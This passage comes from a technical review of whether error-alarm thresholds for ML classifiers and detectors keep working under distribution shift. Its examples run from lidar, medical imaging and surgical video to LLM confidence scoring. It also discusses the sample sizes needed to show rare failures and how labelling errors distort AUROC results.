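At the 1% limit, only the transfer of the position score's threshold from nuScenes to KITTI failed on all five divisions. Two transfers between distances failed on some divisions, and no transfer between clear weather and rain failed. At the 10% limit, transfers from near to far and from clear weather to rain each failed on at least four of the five divisions for at least one of the two scores, while transfers from far to near and from rain to clear weather always passed.

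These are the changes that went with the failures:

| Threshold moved | Score | AUROC | Share of detections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | Position | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | Position | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | Existence | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | Position | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

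Distance has the effect most people would expect. The scores separate correct from wrong detections less well, so the AUROC falls, and there are many more wrong detections. Rabanser and Papernot found a similar decline for classifiers that can abstain. They tested the classifiers on an artificial dataset that they sheared, rotated and moved, and on cancer slides from a new hospital. The classifiers became confidently wrong as the shift grew.

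In rain the AUROC went from 0.844 to 0.856. The rise is too small to mean anything, since the rain data come from only 24 recorded scenes, but there was no sign of a decline. Yet at the threshold that Patel and Jung had chosen in clear weather to meet the 10% limit, the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in a frame rose from 0.09 to 0.17. The threshold was at nearly the same point on both ROC curves, so the alarm flagged about the same share of errors as before and about the same share of correct detections.

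The higher error rate explains a good part of this. Pooled over all frames, 12% of the accepted detections were wrong in clear weather. If only the error rate changes, from 33% to 42%, the formula for residual error predicts 17% in rain, which is what Patel and Jung measured. The per-frame average rose more steeply than the pooled share because the wrong detections were also distributed differently over the frames. It is harder to attribute the change to the rain itself, because the rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic.

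The score separated errors from correct detections far better on KITTI than on nuScenes, but the threshold set on nuScenes still failed on KITTI. The networks disagreed less about positions on KITTI, where the median position score for correct detections was 0.12, compared with 0.23 on nuScenes, so the nuScenes threshold was far too lenient. With the threshold for the 10% limit, the hit rate (the share of wrong detections flagged) fell from 92% on nuScenes to about 75% on KITTI. Each dataset had its own separately trained ensemble, so the result is as much a reason not to copy a threshold to a retrained detector as it is a reason not to copy one to a new place.

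A threshold can also fail when it is applied to easier data. On nuScenes, a smaller share of near detections than far ones was wrong, but the existence score's threshold for the 1% limit still failed on three of the five divisions when it was chosen on far detections and applied to near ones. It was higher than the threshold chosen on near detections, so it let through more of the near errors.

Many transferred thresholds met the 1% limit, but those that did kept at most 29% of the correct detections. The transfer can't explain much of this loss, because thresholds used in the condition where they were set also rejected most correct detections, as noted in the previous section.

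All of these results treat each frame as independent evidence, although consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead of frames, they could reach a verdict on hardly any transfer. The AUROCs and the shares of wrong detections still describe these recordings well, but they are weak evidence about rain or distance in general.

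### Thresholds at new hospitals

Classifiers trained at one hospital are often meant for others with different scanners and patients, which allows a similar test. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (Sadib, Mukit and colleagues, 2026) describes an ensemble of five networks that judges whether a thyroid lump is malignant. The system refers an image to a radiologist if the networks disagree too much or if the estimated probability of cancer is neither high nor low. Otherwise it recommends a biopsy or suggests that none is needed. The researchers fixed every threshold on one public dataset and applied the system unchanged to another.

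One threshold on disagreement was meant to let 50% of images through, but on the new dataset it let through 20.5% because the networks disagreed more. This shift towards higher disagreement scores seems at first to err on the safe side. With a looser set of thresholds, meant to let 80% of images past the disagreement check, the share sent to a radiologist rose from 31% in the original tests to 63% on the new dataset.

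But the recommendations that remained also got worse. Under the looser thresholds, the share of biopsy recommendations that were for malignant lumps fell from 95.1% to 62.4%. Some of that drop was inevitable, since 71% of the lumps in the first dataset were malignant and only 38% in the second. If the system had handled malignant and benign lumps as well as before, this change alone would have lowered the share to about 83%. The rest of the drop means that the system made more mistakes and the extra referrals didn't catch enough of them. Referring more cases on new data therefore doesn't necessarily protect patients better.

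*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, from November 2026, took a convolutional network and a vision transformer trained on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. The thresholds that failed were type 1 thresholds, which decide whether the network reports a disease, but an alarm threshold can fail in the same way.

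The convolutional network's average AUROC for diagnosis fell only from 0.857 at the original hospital to 0.824 at Stanford, and it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. (The two figures for the original hospital differ because Stanford and Hanoi have labels for different diseases.) But the share of patients with fluid in the lungs whom the network identified fell from 42% at the original hospital to 0.8% at Stanford (one case out of 121). For enlarged hearts, the share fell from 41% to 14%. The network still ranked patients well for both conditions, with AUROCs above 0.82, so the scores had evidently fallen while the thresholds stayed the same. The direction of the change wasn't predictable, since the transformer detected 70% of cases of collapsed lung tissue at Stanford, up from 50% at the original hospital.

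The study's main question was how to detect wrong diagnoses. The networks' confidence, measured as the distance from the diagnostic threshold, had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.69 for detecting errors among the diseases they reported. That is modest, but it held at every hospital. In Hanoi, 57% of the diseases that the convolutional network reported were false positives, and keeping only the half it was more confident about lowered this to 42%.

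The researchers also tried a second signal, based on heat maps of the image areas that had influenced the network. They measured how strongly the heat was concentrated on the chest and combined this with confidence, using weights fitted at the original hospital. Greater concentration was associated with slightly more errors at that hospital but with fewer in Hanoi. The combined signal therefore did worse in Hanoi than confidence alone, with an AUROC lower by 0.023. This kind of reversal is worse than a shift of the scores along the scale, because changing the threshold can't correct it.

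### How pooled data flatter an alarm

Engineers often test an alarm on data from several conditions at once. The alarm can then get a high AUROC just by distinguishing the conditions.

Suppose a test set has 100 clean images, of which the classifier gets 5 wrong, and 100 blurred images, of which it gets 80 wrong. An alarm gives every clean image a score of 0 and every blurred image a score of 1. It can't separate errors from correct predictions within either group, so its AUROC in each is 0.5, but its AUROC on all 200 images is 0.88. Jaeger and colleagues made a related complaint about outlier detection, where many tests measure whether a score detects unfamiliar images, regardless of whether the classifier got them wrong.

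*Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) describes an alarm for surgical video. A network marks the surgeon's instruments in each frame, and the alarm has to flag the frames that the network marks badly. It combines 22 measurements, including the network's confidence, the shape of the marked area, its change since the last frame, and the brightness and sharpness of the image. To simulate distribution shift, the researchers degraded 825 test frames with six kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity, producing 24,750 corrupted frames.

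To check that the alarm wasn't merely detecting corruption, they tested whether it could separate good from bad markings among the corrupted frames alone. Its AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.594 for the network's entropy. They conclude that the alarm predicts failure and doesn't just detect degraded images.

That conclusion is right, but 0.946 overstates the alarm's performance. Leaving out the clean frames removes only part of the shortcut, because a slightly blurred frame is still much easier for the network than a badly blurred one. Within a single level of severity, the alarm's AUROC was between 0.807 and 0.861. Entropy's was between 0.366 and 0.505, so it was no better than guessing at any level and clearly worse at one of them. A surgeon whose camera has a constant slight blur would get the alarm's within-level performance, which is lower than 0.946.

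Entropy isn't always this poor. On SAM2, a different segmentation network, it had an AUROC of 0.988, while the alarm, applied without retraining, had 0.930.

Pooling does more harm to the threshold than to the AUROC. Pham and colleagues set one threshold for all corrupted frames so that the alarm would miss 10% of the failures:

| Severity | Failures missed with one threshold | Failures missed with a threshold per severity |
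|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| All | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The single threshold met its target overall, with a 10% miss rate, but missed half of the failures at the mildest severity. Those failures get lower scores because the images look nearly normal. They are also few, making up at most about 11% of all failures given the overall miss rate. A hospital with good cameras would see mostly mild corruption, so its miss rate could be closer to 50% than to 10%.

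The X-ray study shows the same effect across diseases. For the convolutional network, the AUROC of the heat-map signal rose from 0.484 at the original hospital to 0.618 in Hanoi, mostly because the mix of diseases changed and error rates differ between diseases. Within single diseases, the median AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.53.

### Why pooled scores stop being Gaussian

Pooling also undermines d', even if the equal-variance Gaussian model holds in every condition. Suppose that in clear weather the scores of correct predictions have mean 0 and those of errors have mean 1.5, and that fog raises both means by 2. If all standard deviations are 1, d' is 1.5 in both kinds of weather. After pooling, the scores of correct predictions are a mixture of two Gaussians with means 0 and 2, and those of errors are a mixture of two with means 1.5 and 3.5. Neither mixture is Gaussian. The shape of each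 depends on the share of scores that comes from each condition, and these shares usually differ between correct predictions and errors.

The table shows the pooled d' for half clear weather and half fog, in one case with error rates of 5% and 40% and in the other with the same error rate in both:

| Threshold | d' in each condition | Pooled d', error rates 5% and 40% | Pooled d', equal error rates |
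|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.91 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.77 | 1.27 |

No pooled d' equals 1.5, the value within each condition. When fog raises both the scores and the error rate, pooling counts the higher scores in fog as error detection, so d' is too high. When fog raises only the scores, the increase adds noise, so d' is too low. The AUROC is 0.856 in each condition, but pooling raises it to 0.909 in the first case and lowers it to 0.767 in the second.

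The pooled d' also depends on the threshold. With equal error rates, it is lowest near the middle and higher on both sides, so the z-ROC isn't a straight line. Someone who looked only at the pooled data might conclude that the scores don't fit the Gaussian model, when the line actually bends because the data come from two conditions. Plotting a separate z-ROC for each condition would show this.

### Setting a threshold for each condition

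If scores shift between conditions, the obvious remedy is to shift the threshold too. In the fog example, raising the threshold by 2 in fog gives the same hit rate and false alarm rate as in clear weather. When conditions vary gradually, as with rain or distance, an engineer can fit a trend instead of setting a separate threshold for every level. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* describes this for medical tests. One regression predicts the average test value of healthy people from a variable such as age, and another does the same for ill people. Together they give an ROC curve and a cut-off for every age.

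For the surgical alarm, separate thresholds brought the miss rate close to 10% at every severity, as the table of missed failures shows. They also raised the false alarm rate from 17.6% to 34.2% over all corrupted frames, and from 12.8% to 58.7% at the mildest severity. The original threshold had hidden how hard it is to spot failures in nearly normal images, and correcting it couldn't make the task any easier. Pham and colleagues say the alarm is not ready for clinical use.

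The system also has to identify which condition it is in. Pham and colleagues knew the severity of the corruption because they had added it, but in an operating theatre the system would have to estimate it from the image. For lidar, the position of the box gives the distance, but detecting the weather requires a rain sensor, and Patel and Jung point out that the safety analysis then has to allow for the sensor's errors. They also tried a single threshold strict enough to pass in both near and far conditions. It never failed in either and needs no information about the condition, but it rejects more correct detections at close range than necessary.

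An alarm can miss the same share of errors in clear weather and in fog, yet leave a higher error rate among the predictions it accepts in fog. Suppose it catches 92% of errors and flags 46% of correct predictions in both conditions. If 5% of all predictions are wrong in clear weather and 40% are wrong in fog, the error rate among accepted predictions is 0.8% in clear weather and 9% in fog. An engineer who wants accepted predictions to be equally reliable in both conditions needs a stricter alarm in fog, even after correcting for the higher scores there.

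### Reweighting old data

The engineer can also reweight the old labelled data to match the new conditions. If the new road has more fog, the engineer gives foggy examples more weight when choosing the threshold. This requires an estimate of how the mix of conditions has changed, but no new labels.

Old data contain information about the effect of a shift only if the classifier is as likely as before to be right on any given input. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) includes an example that meets this condition and one that doesn't. In the first, the new data contain more of the inputs that were always hard, but each input is exactly as hard as it was. In the second, a new source of uncertainty makes the classifier less reliable on inputs it used to handle well.

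Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured the difference on software that sorts users' requests by what they want. Some requests fit none of its classes, so any label is wrong. The system had to be right on at least 90% of the requests it accepted. When the researchers raised the share of unanswerable requests to 30%, the old threshold gave an accuracy of only 75.3% among accepted requests. They then compared three remedies. One was to choose a new threshold on freshly labelled requests, and the other two reweighted the old data:

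| Threshold | Accuracy among accepted requests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted with the true mix | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Reweighted with an estimated mix | 86.7% | 68.7% |

Reweighting with the true mix met the target but accepted fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting with a mix estimated from unlabelled data, which is what an engineer would normally have, closed most of the gap but still missed the target.

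In a second experiment, the researchers kept the requests the same but turned some of the confident correct answers into errors. This could happen in a real system if the right answer to a familiar request changed. Reweighting cannot help here, because the old and new requests look the same. Choosing a new threshold on freshly labelled data worked when the change affected 5% of these answers, with an accuracy of 91.3% and a coverage of 51.7%. At 10%, no threshold passed and the system had to reject everything, so users would get no answers. That is still the correct result when the errors look just like the best predictions.

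### Testing in the new condition

Only fresh labels can deal with all five changes, because they let developers measure the residual error directly. The X-ray study recommends retuning diagnostic thresholds on a local sample before a hospital uses them. Patel and Jung want the threshold tested in every condition that could trigger dangerous behaviour under ISO 21448, with the share of correct detections that remain reported beside the result. If the threshold fails in a condition, the developer can select a new one for it, add a safeguard elsewhere in the vehicle, or keep the car from driving itself in that condition.

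Labels are expensive, so it makes sense to watch for warning signs that don't need them. The easiest to track is the share of predictions that the alarm flags. If all scores fall by 0.5 in the example at the start of this section, that share drops from 48% to 30%, which should be easy to notice. The thyroid system's rise in referrals would have been just as visible on the first day. But a steady alarm rate is weak evidence that the threshold still works, because the fourfold rise in the error rate moved the share only from 48% to 55%, and Priye and colleagues' changed answers wouldn't move it at all.

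Occasional labels during operation are of limited help in detecting a decline. Priye and colleagues simulated a monitor that obtains the correct answer for 5% of requests and checks for a decline at regular intervals. When 2.5% of the confident correct answers had turned into errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 checked requests only 11.3% of the time. By then the system would have accepted many wrong answers, so a threshold used in a car or a hospital needs this testing before anyone relies on it in a new place.

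## How many errors must be observed, and what do wrong labels do to the result?

Testing whether a classifier's uncertainty reveals its errors takes a lot of data if the classifier is good, because it makes few errors. A classifier that is right 95% of the time makes only about 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, which limits how precisely an engineer can measure how well uncertainty detects them. If annotators mark even a few correct predictions as wrong, they can badly distort such a small set of errors.

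### The standard error of the AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error of the AUROC, which is how far a measured AUROC typically falls from the value that unlimited data would give. For n₁ errors, n₀ correct predictions and an AUROC of A, it is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

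Q₁ is the probability that two random errors both have higher uncertainty scores than one random correct prediction. Q₂ is the probability that one random error has a higher score than two random correct predictions. Researchers often use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact when the scores follow exponential distributions.

With an AUROC of 0.85, 50 errors and 950 correct predictions, the three terms in the brackets are 0.13, 0.81 and 55.6. Dividing their sum by the 47,500 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.035. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 0.92, so the classifier's uncertainty could be a mediocre or a very good indicator of its errors.

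The last term is by far the largest, and after the division it is roughly (Q₂ − A²)/n₁, which doesn't depend on the number of correct predictions:

| Errors | Correct predictions | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.035 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 9,500 | 0.034 | 0.78 to 0.92 |
| 500 | 950 | 0.012 | 0.83 to 0.87 |

With 50 errors and 950 correct predictions, ten times as many errors would cut the standard error by two thirds, while adding correct predictions in the same proportion would barely reduce it. This is because the 47,500 pairs of one error and one correct prediction all reuse the same 50 errors. A single error with a very low uncertainty score ranks below the correct prediction in most of its 950 pairs.

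Estimating the AUROC to within ±0.02 requires about 570 observed errors. Collecting that many takes about 11,400 labelled predictions at an error rate of 5%, and over 110,000 at 0.5%.

Researchers can use the formula before or after collecting data. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of lung patients, uses it to check whether 41 patients who improve rapidly and 152 who don't would be enough. With an expected AUROC of 0.75, these group sizes give a standard error of 0.047.

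The shortcuts are approximate. In Hanley and McNeil's example, where a reader rated 109 brain scans, the shortcuts give a standard error of 0.033, and estimating Q₁ and Q₂ from the ratings gives 0.032. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, also found that the shortcuts agreed closely with a method that estimates the variance from the data, except with only 8 or 16 positive cases. But the distributions matter more when correct predictions far outnumber errors. With 50 errors and 950 correct predictions, the shortcuts give a standard error of 0.035, but two Gaussians with equal variances would give 0.027.

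### Showing that failures are rare

A safety case usually needs a claim about one threshold, such as "at most 1% of accepted predictions are wrong". Even if an engineer checks many accepted predictions and finds no errors, that could be luck, and the true error rate could still be above 1%.

Suppose the true failure rate is exactly the limit α. The probability that n independent units all pass is then (1 − α)ⁿ, and it is lower still if the true rate is higher. To keep the chance of a false conclusion at or below δ, the engineer needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms, and dividing by ln(1 − α), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

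n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

For δ = 5%, the smallest numbers of units are:

| Limit to be shown | Independent units, none of them a failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The minimum is close to 3/α (the rule of three). A stricter limit raises it a lot, but a smaller δ raises it fairly little. Patel and Jung allow a 5% chance of error when they select a threshold and 2.5% when they test it on separate data. At a limit of 1%, halving δ from 5% to 2.5% raises the minimum only from 299 to 368.

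The unit to count is an accepted prediction for the residual error and an error for the miss rate. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes at least 299 errors, even if the alarm flags every one. To find that many, an engineer would have to label about 6,000 predictions at an error rate of 5%, and about 60,000 at 0.5%, so improving the classifier makes its alarm harder to test. The virus-particle classifier made 51 errors on its validation data. Even if its alarm had caught all of them, that would only have shown a miss rate below 5.7%.

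These are minimum numbers, and most good systems would need more. The minimum for a 1% limit rises from 299 accepted predictions to 473 if one of them is an error, and to 628 if two are. If an alarm's true residual error rate is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no errors in 299 accepted predictions is only 22%. If the true rate is 0.8%, an engineer needs about 14,000 accepted predictions for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 1%.

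It can take much less data to show that a limit is exceeded. Patel and Jung note that a few units with many wrong detections can be enough.

### Frames from the same recording

The bound requires independent units, and neighbouring video frames aren't independent. If a lidar detector mistakes a trailer for a car, it will probably make the same mistake half a second later, when the trailer is in nearly the same position. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, with an annotated frame every half second, or about 40 in total. If those 40 frames always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one test. In that extreme case, 299 frames without a failure could come from just eight scenes, which would show only that the failure rate is below 31%.

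Real frames from the same scene are between identical and independent. A common approximation for the effective number of units is n/[1 + (m − 1)r], where n is the number of frames, m is the number per scene and r is the correlation between frames of the same scene. For 6,000 frames in 150 scenes, this gives about 1,220 effective units if r is 0.1 and about 290 if r is 0.5.

Patel and Jung ran their analysis once counting frames and once counting recorded sequences. They had 240 outcomes, each for one combination of transfer, uncertainty score, limit and random division of the data. When they counted frames, they could conclude whether the transferred threshold met or exceeded its limit in 168 of these outcomes, but when they counted sequences, they could do so in only 5. In all 5, the threshold met the loosest limit, 10%, so every failed transfer described earlier depends on counting frames.

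Dividing the frames at random could also have put neighbouring frames in both the selection data and the test data. To check this, Patel and Jung kept each sequence in one part but still counted frames as the units. The most consistent failures appeared again, so the drop from 168 to 5 comes mainly from having fewer units and doesn't show that the thresholds work.

Counting sequences instead of frames discards some information, since 40 frames are more informative than one. But it is the better choice for a safety claim unless someone has measured the dependence between frames. Even whole sequences may be related, because some nuScenes scenes come from the same drive and share the same day and weather.

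The public datasets are too small for this standard. The nuScenes validation data have 150 scenes, half of the 299 needed just to select a threshold at a 1% limit. Each rain test had at most 12 scenes, and 12 scenes without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 22%. Repeating the analysis on five random divisions doesn't add evidence, because each division uses the same recordings.

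The standard error of the AUROC has the same problem. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* cautions that the Hanley–McNeil formula may understate the uncertainty when several lesions come from one patient.

### What a few wrong labels do

More data reduces chance variation but doesn't correct wrong labels. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out what happens to the AUROC when mistakes in the labels are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Their formula simplifies to

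measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + q − 1)

where A is the true AUROC, p is the share of predictions labelled correct that really are correct, and q is the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Such mistakes pull the AUROC towards 0.5.

When errors are rare, even a small share of mislabelled correct predictions lowers q a lot. Take the earlier alarm with a d' of 1.5, whose classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 predictions, and suppose that annotators mark some of the correct ones as wrong:

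| Correct predictions marked as wrong | Labelled errors | Measured AUROC | Measured residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 0.856 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 595 | 0.799 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 975 | 0.683 | 5.7% |

If annotators mark 1% of correct predictions as errors, the alarm appears to exceed a residual error limit of 1% even though it meets that limit. No alarm could be shown to meet a limit of 0.1% with these labels. If annotators instead mark 5% of the real errors as correct, the AUROC barely changes, dropping from 0.856 to 0.855.

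The correct predictions mislabelled as errors are all among the labelled errors, so in the 1% case an engineer can find them by checking 595 predictions instead of 10,000.

Labelling mistakes related to the uncertainty score are worse, because they can make a bad score look good. Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores with seven automatic methods of marking language models' answers. Some marking methods favour short answers, and some scores rise with answer length. Under the methods based on word overlap or text similarity, length alone was a competitive uncertainty score. Length came last when another language model judged whether the answers were right, which was the kind of marking that agreed best with human judgments on 450 answers.

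### The scorer that missed half of one model's correct answers

Cacioli's first study of language models had a similar problem. Its scorer accepted an answer if it was at least 85% similar to a listed answer. Suppose the listed answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The scorer marks this correct answer as wrong because most of its characters have no match in the listed answer, so the similarity is about 36%.

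Cacioli compared 1,200 of the scorer's decisions with human judgments and found that it missed 30.1% of the correct answers. He assumed that it missed them at about the same rate in every condition, which would keep comparisons between conditions valid. He also tried similarity thresholds of 80% and 90% and found little change. But that check couldn't reveal this problem, since an answer written as a full sentence fails at all three thresholds.

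The assumption was wrong. In the later paper, Cacioli reports that the scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because some models write much longer answers than others. He added a rule that accepts an answer if it contains a listed answer anywhere, and recomputed everything. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose for all four models, but by very different amounts:

| Model | Accuracy, old labels | Accuracy, corrected | AUROC, old labels | AUROC, corrected |
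|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.839 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.747 | 0.760 |

With the old labels, the less accurate a model was, the more its confidence seemed to reveal about its errors, as measured by meta-I. After the correction, Mistral fell from first to third on meta-I. The rank correlation between meta-I and accuracy weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

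Mistral's AUROC fell when the labels improved, but it would have risen if the labelling mistakes had been random. The scorer must therefore have been more likely to reject Mistral's correct answers when their confidence was low. This is plausibly because answers written as full sentences had lower confidence and were more likely to be rejected.

Under the new labels, the order of the models' z-ROC slopes stayed the same, and temperature still had little effect on how informative confidence is for three of the four models. Results on science and technology questions were still weak; Gemma had been an exception under the old labels. The rank correlation between meta-I and the gain from abstaining rose from 0.80 to 1.00, though that is still based on only four models.

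The share of the corrected scorer's rejections that are wrong still varies between models by a factor of 2.4, so close rankings could change again.

### Cars that the annotators left out

Driving datasets have a similar problem. If a detector finds a real car that the annotators didn't mark, the test counts the detection as an error.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) re-annotated four datasets, with at least 11 people judging each object. On KITTI, the number of objects rose from 39,597 to 63,348. The paper estimates that the original labels missed 41.5% of the visible objects. This overstates the annotators' mistakes, because it includes objects in regions that KITTI deliberately leaves unlabelled. If we count only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new annotators largely agreed, the missing ones amounted to 2.4% of the original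 number. In a smaller check of 97 KITTI images, *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) added 430 objects, 425 of them cars, to the original 566.

The missing labels especially affect confident detections. Penquitt and colleagues took detections that counted as false under the original labels and ranked them by the detector's confidence, which found label errors better than any specialized method they tried. At the best threshold on KITTI, 57% of the detections selected this way pointed to real label errors. Many of a detector's most confident "errors" may therefore be correct. Counting them as errors would make an alarm's AUROC look too low, whereas wrong labels made it look too high for Mistral.

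Patel and Jung excluded 2,454 KITTI detections that were in unlabelled regions or on vans, which reduces the effect of missing labels. But at one of their thresholds they still accepted 1,536 "wrong" detections that had little or no overlap with any annotated object, and they didn't measure how many of these were real cars. Penquitt and colleagues found that the objects missing from annotations were mostly small, hidden or crowded together, and distant cars look small. Missed annotations, rather than detector errors, could therefore explain some of the rise in wrong detections with distance, from 34% to 76% on KITTI.

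These missing labels make the residual error look too high, which is a safe mistake. It is more dangerous when the annotators and the detector both miss a car. That miss isn't counted as an error, so the detector appears to find a larger share of the cars than it really does.
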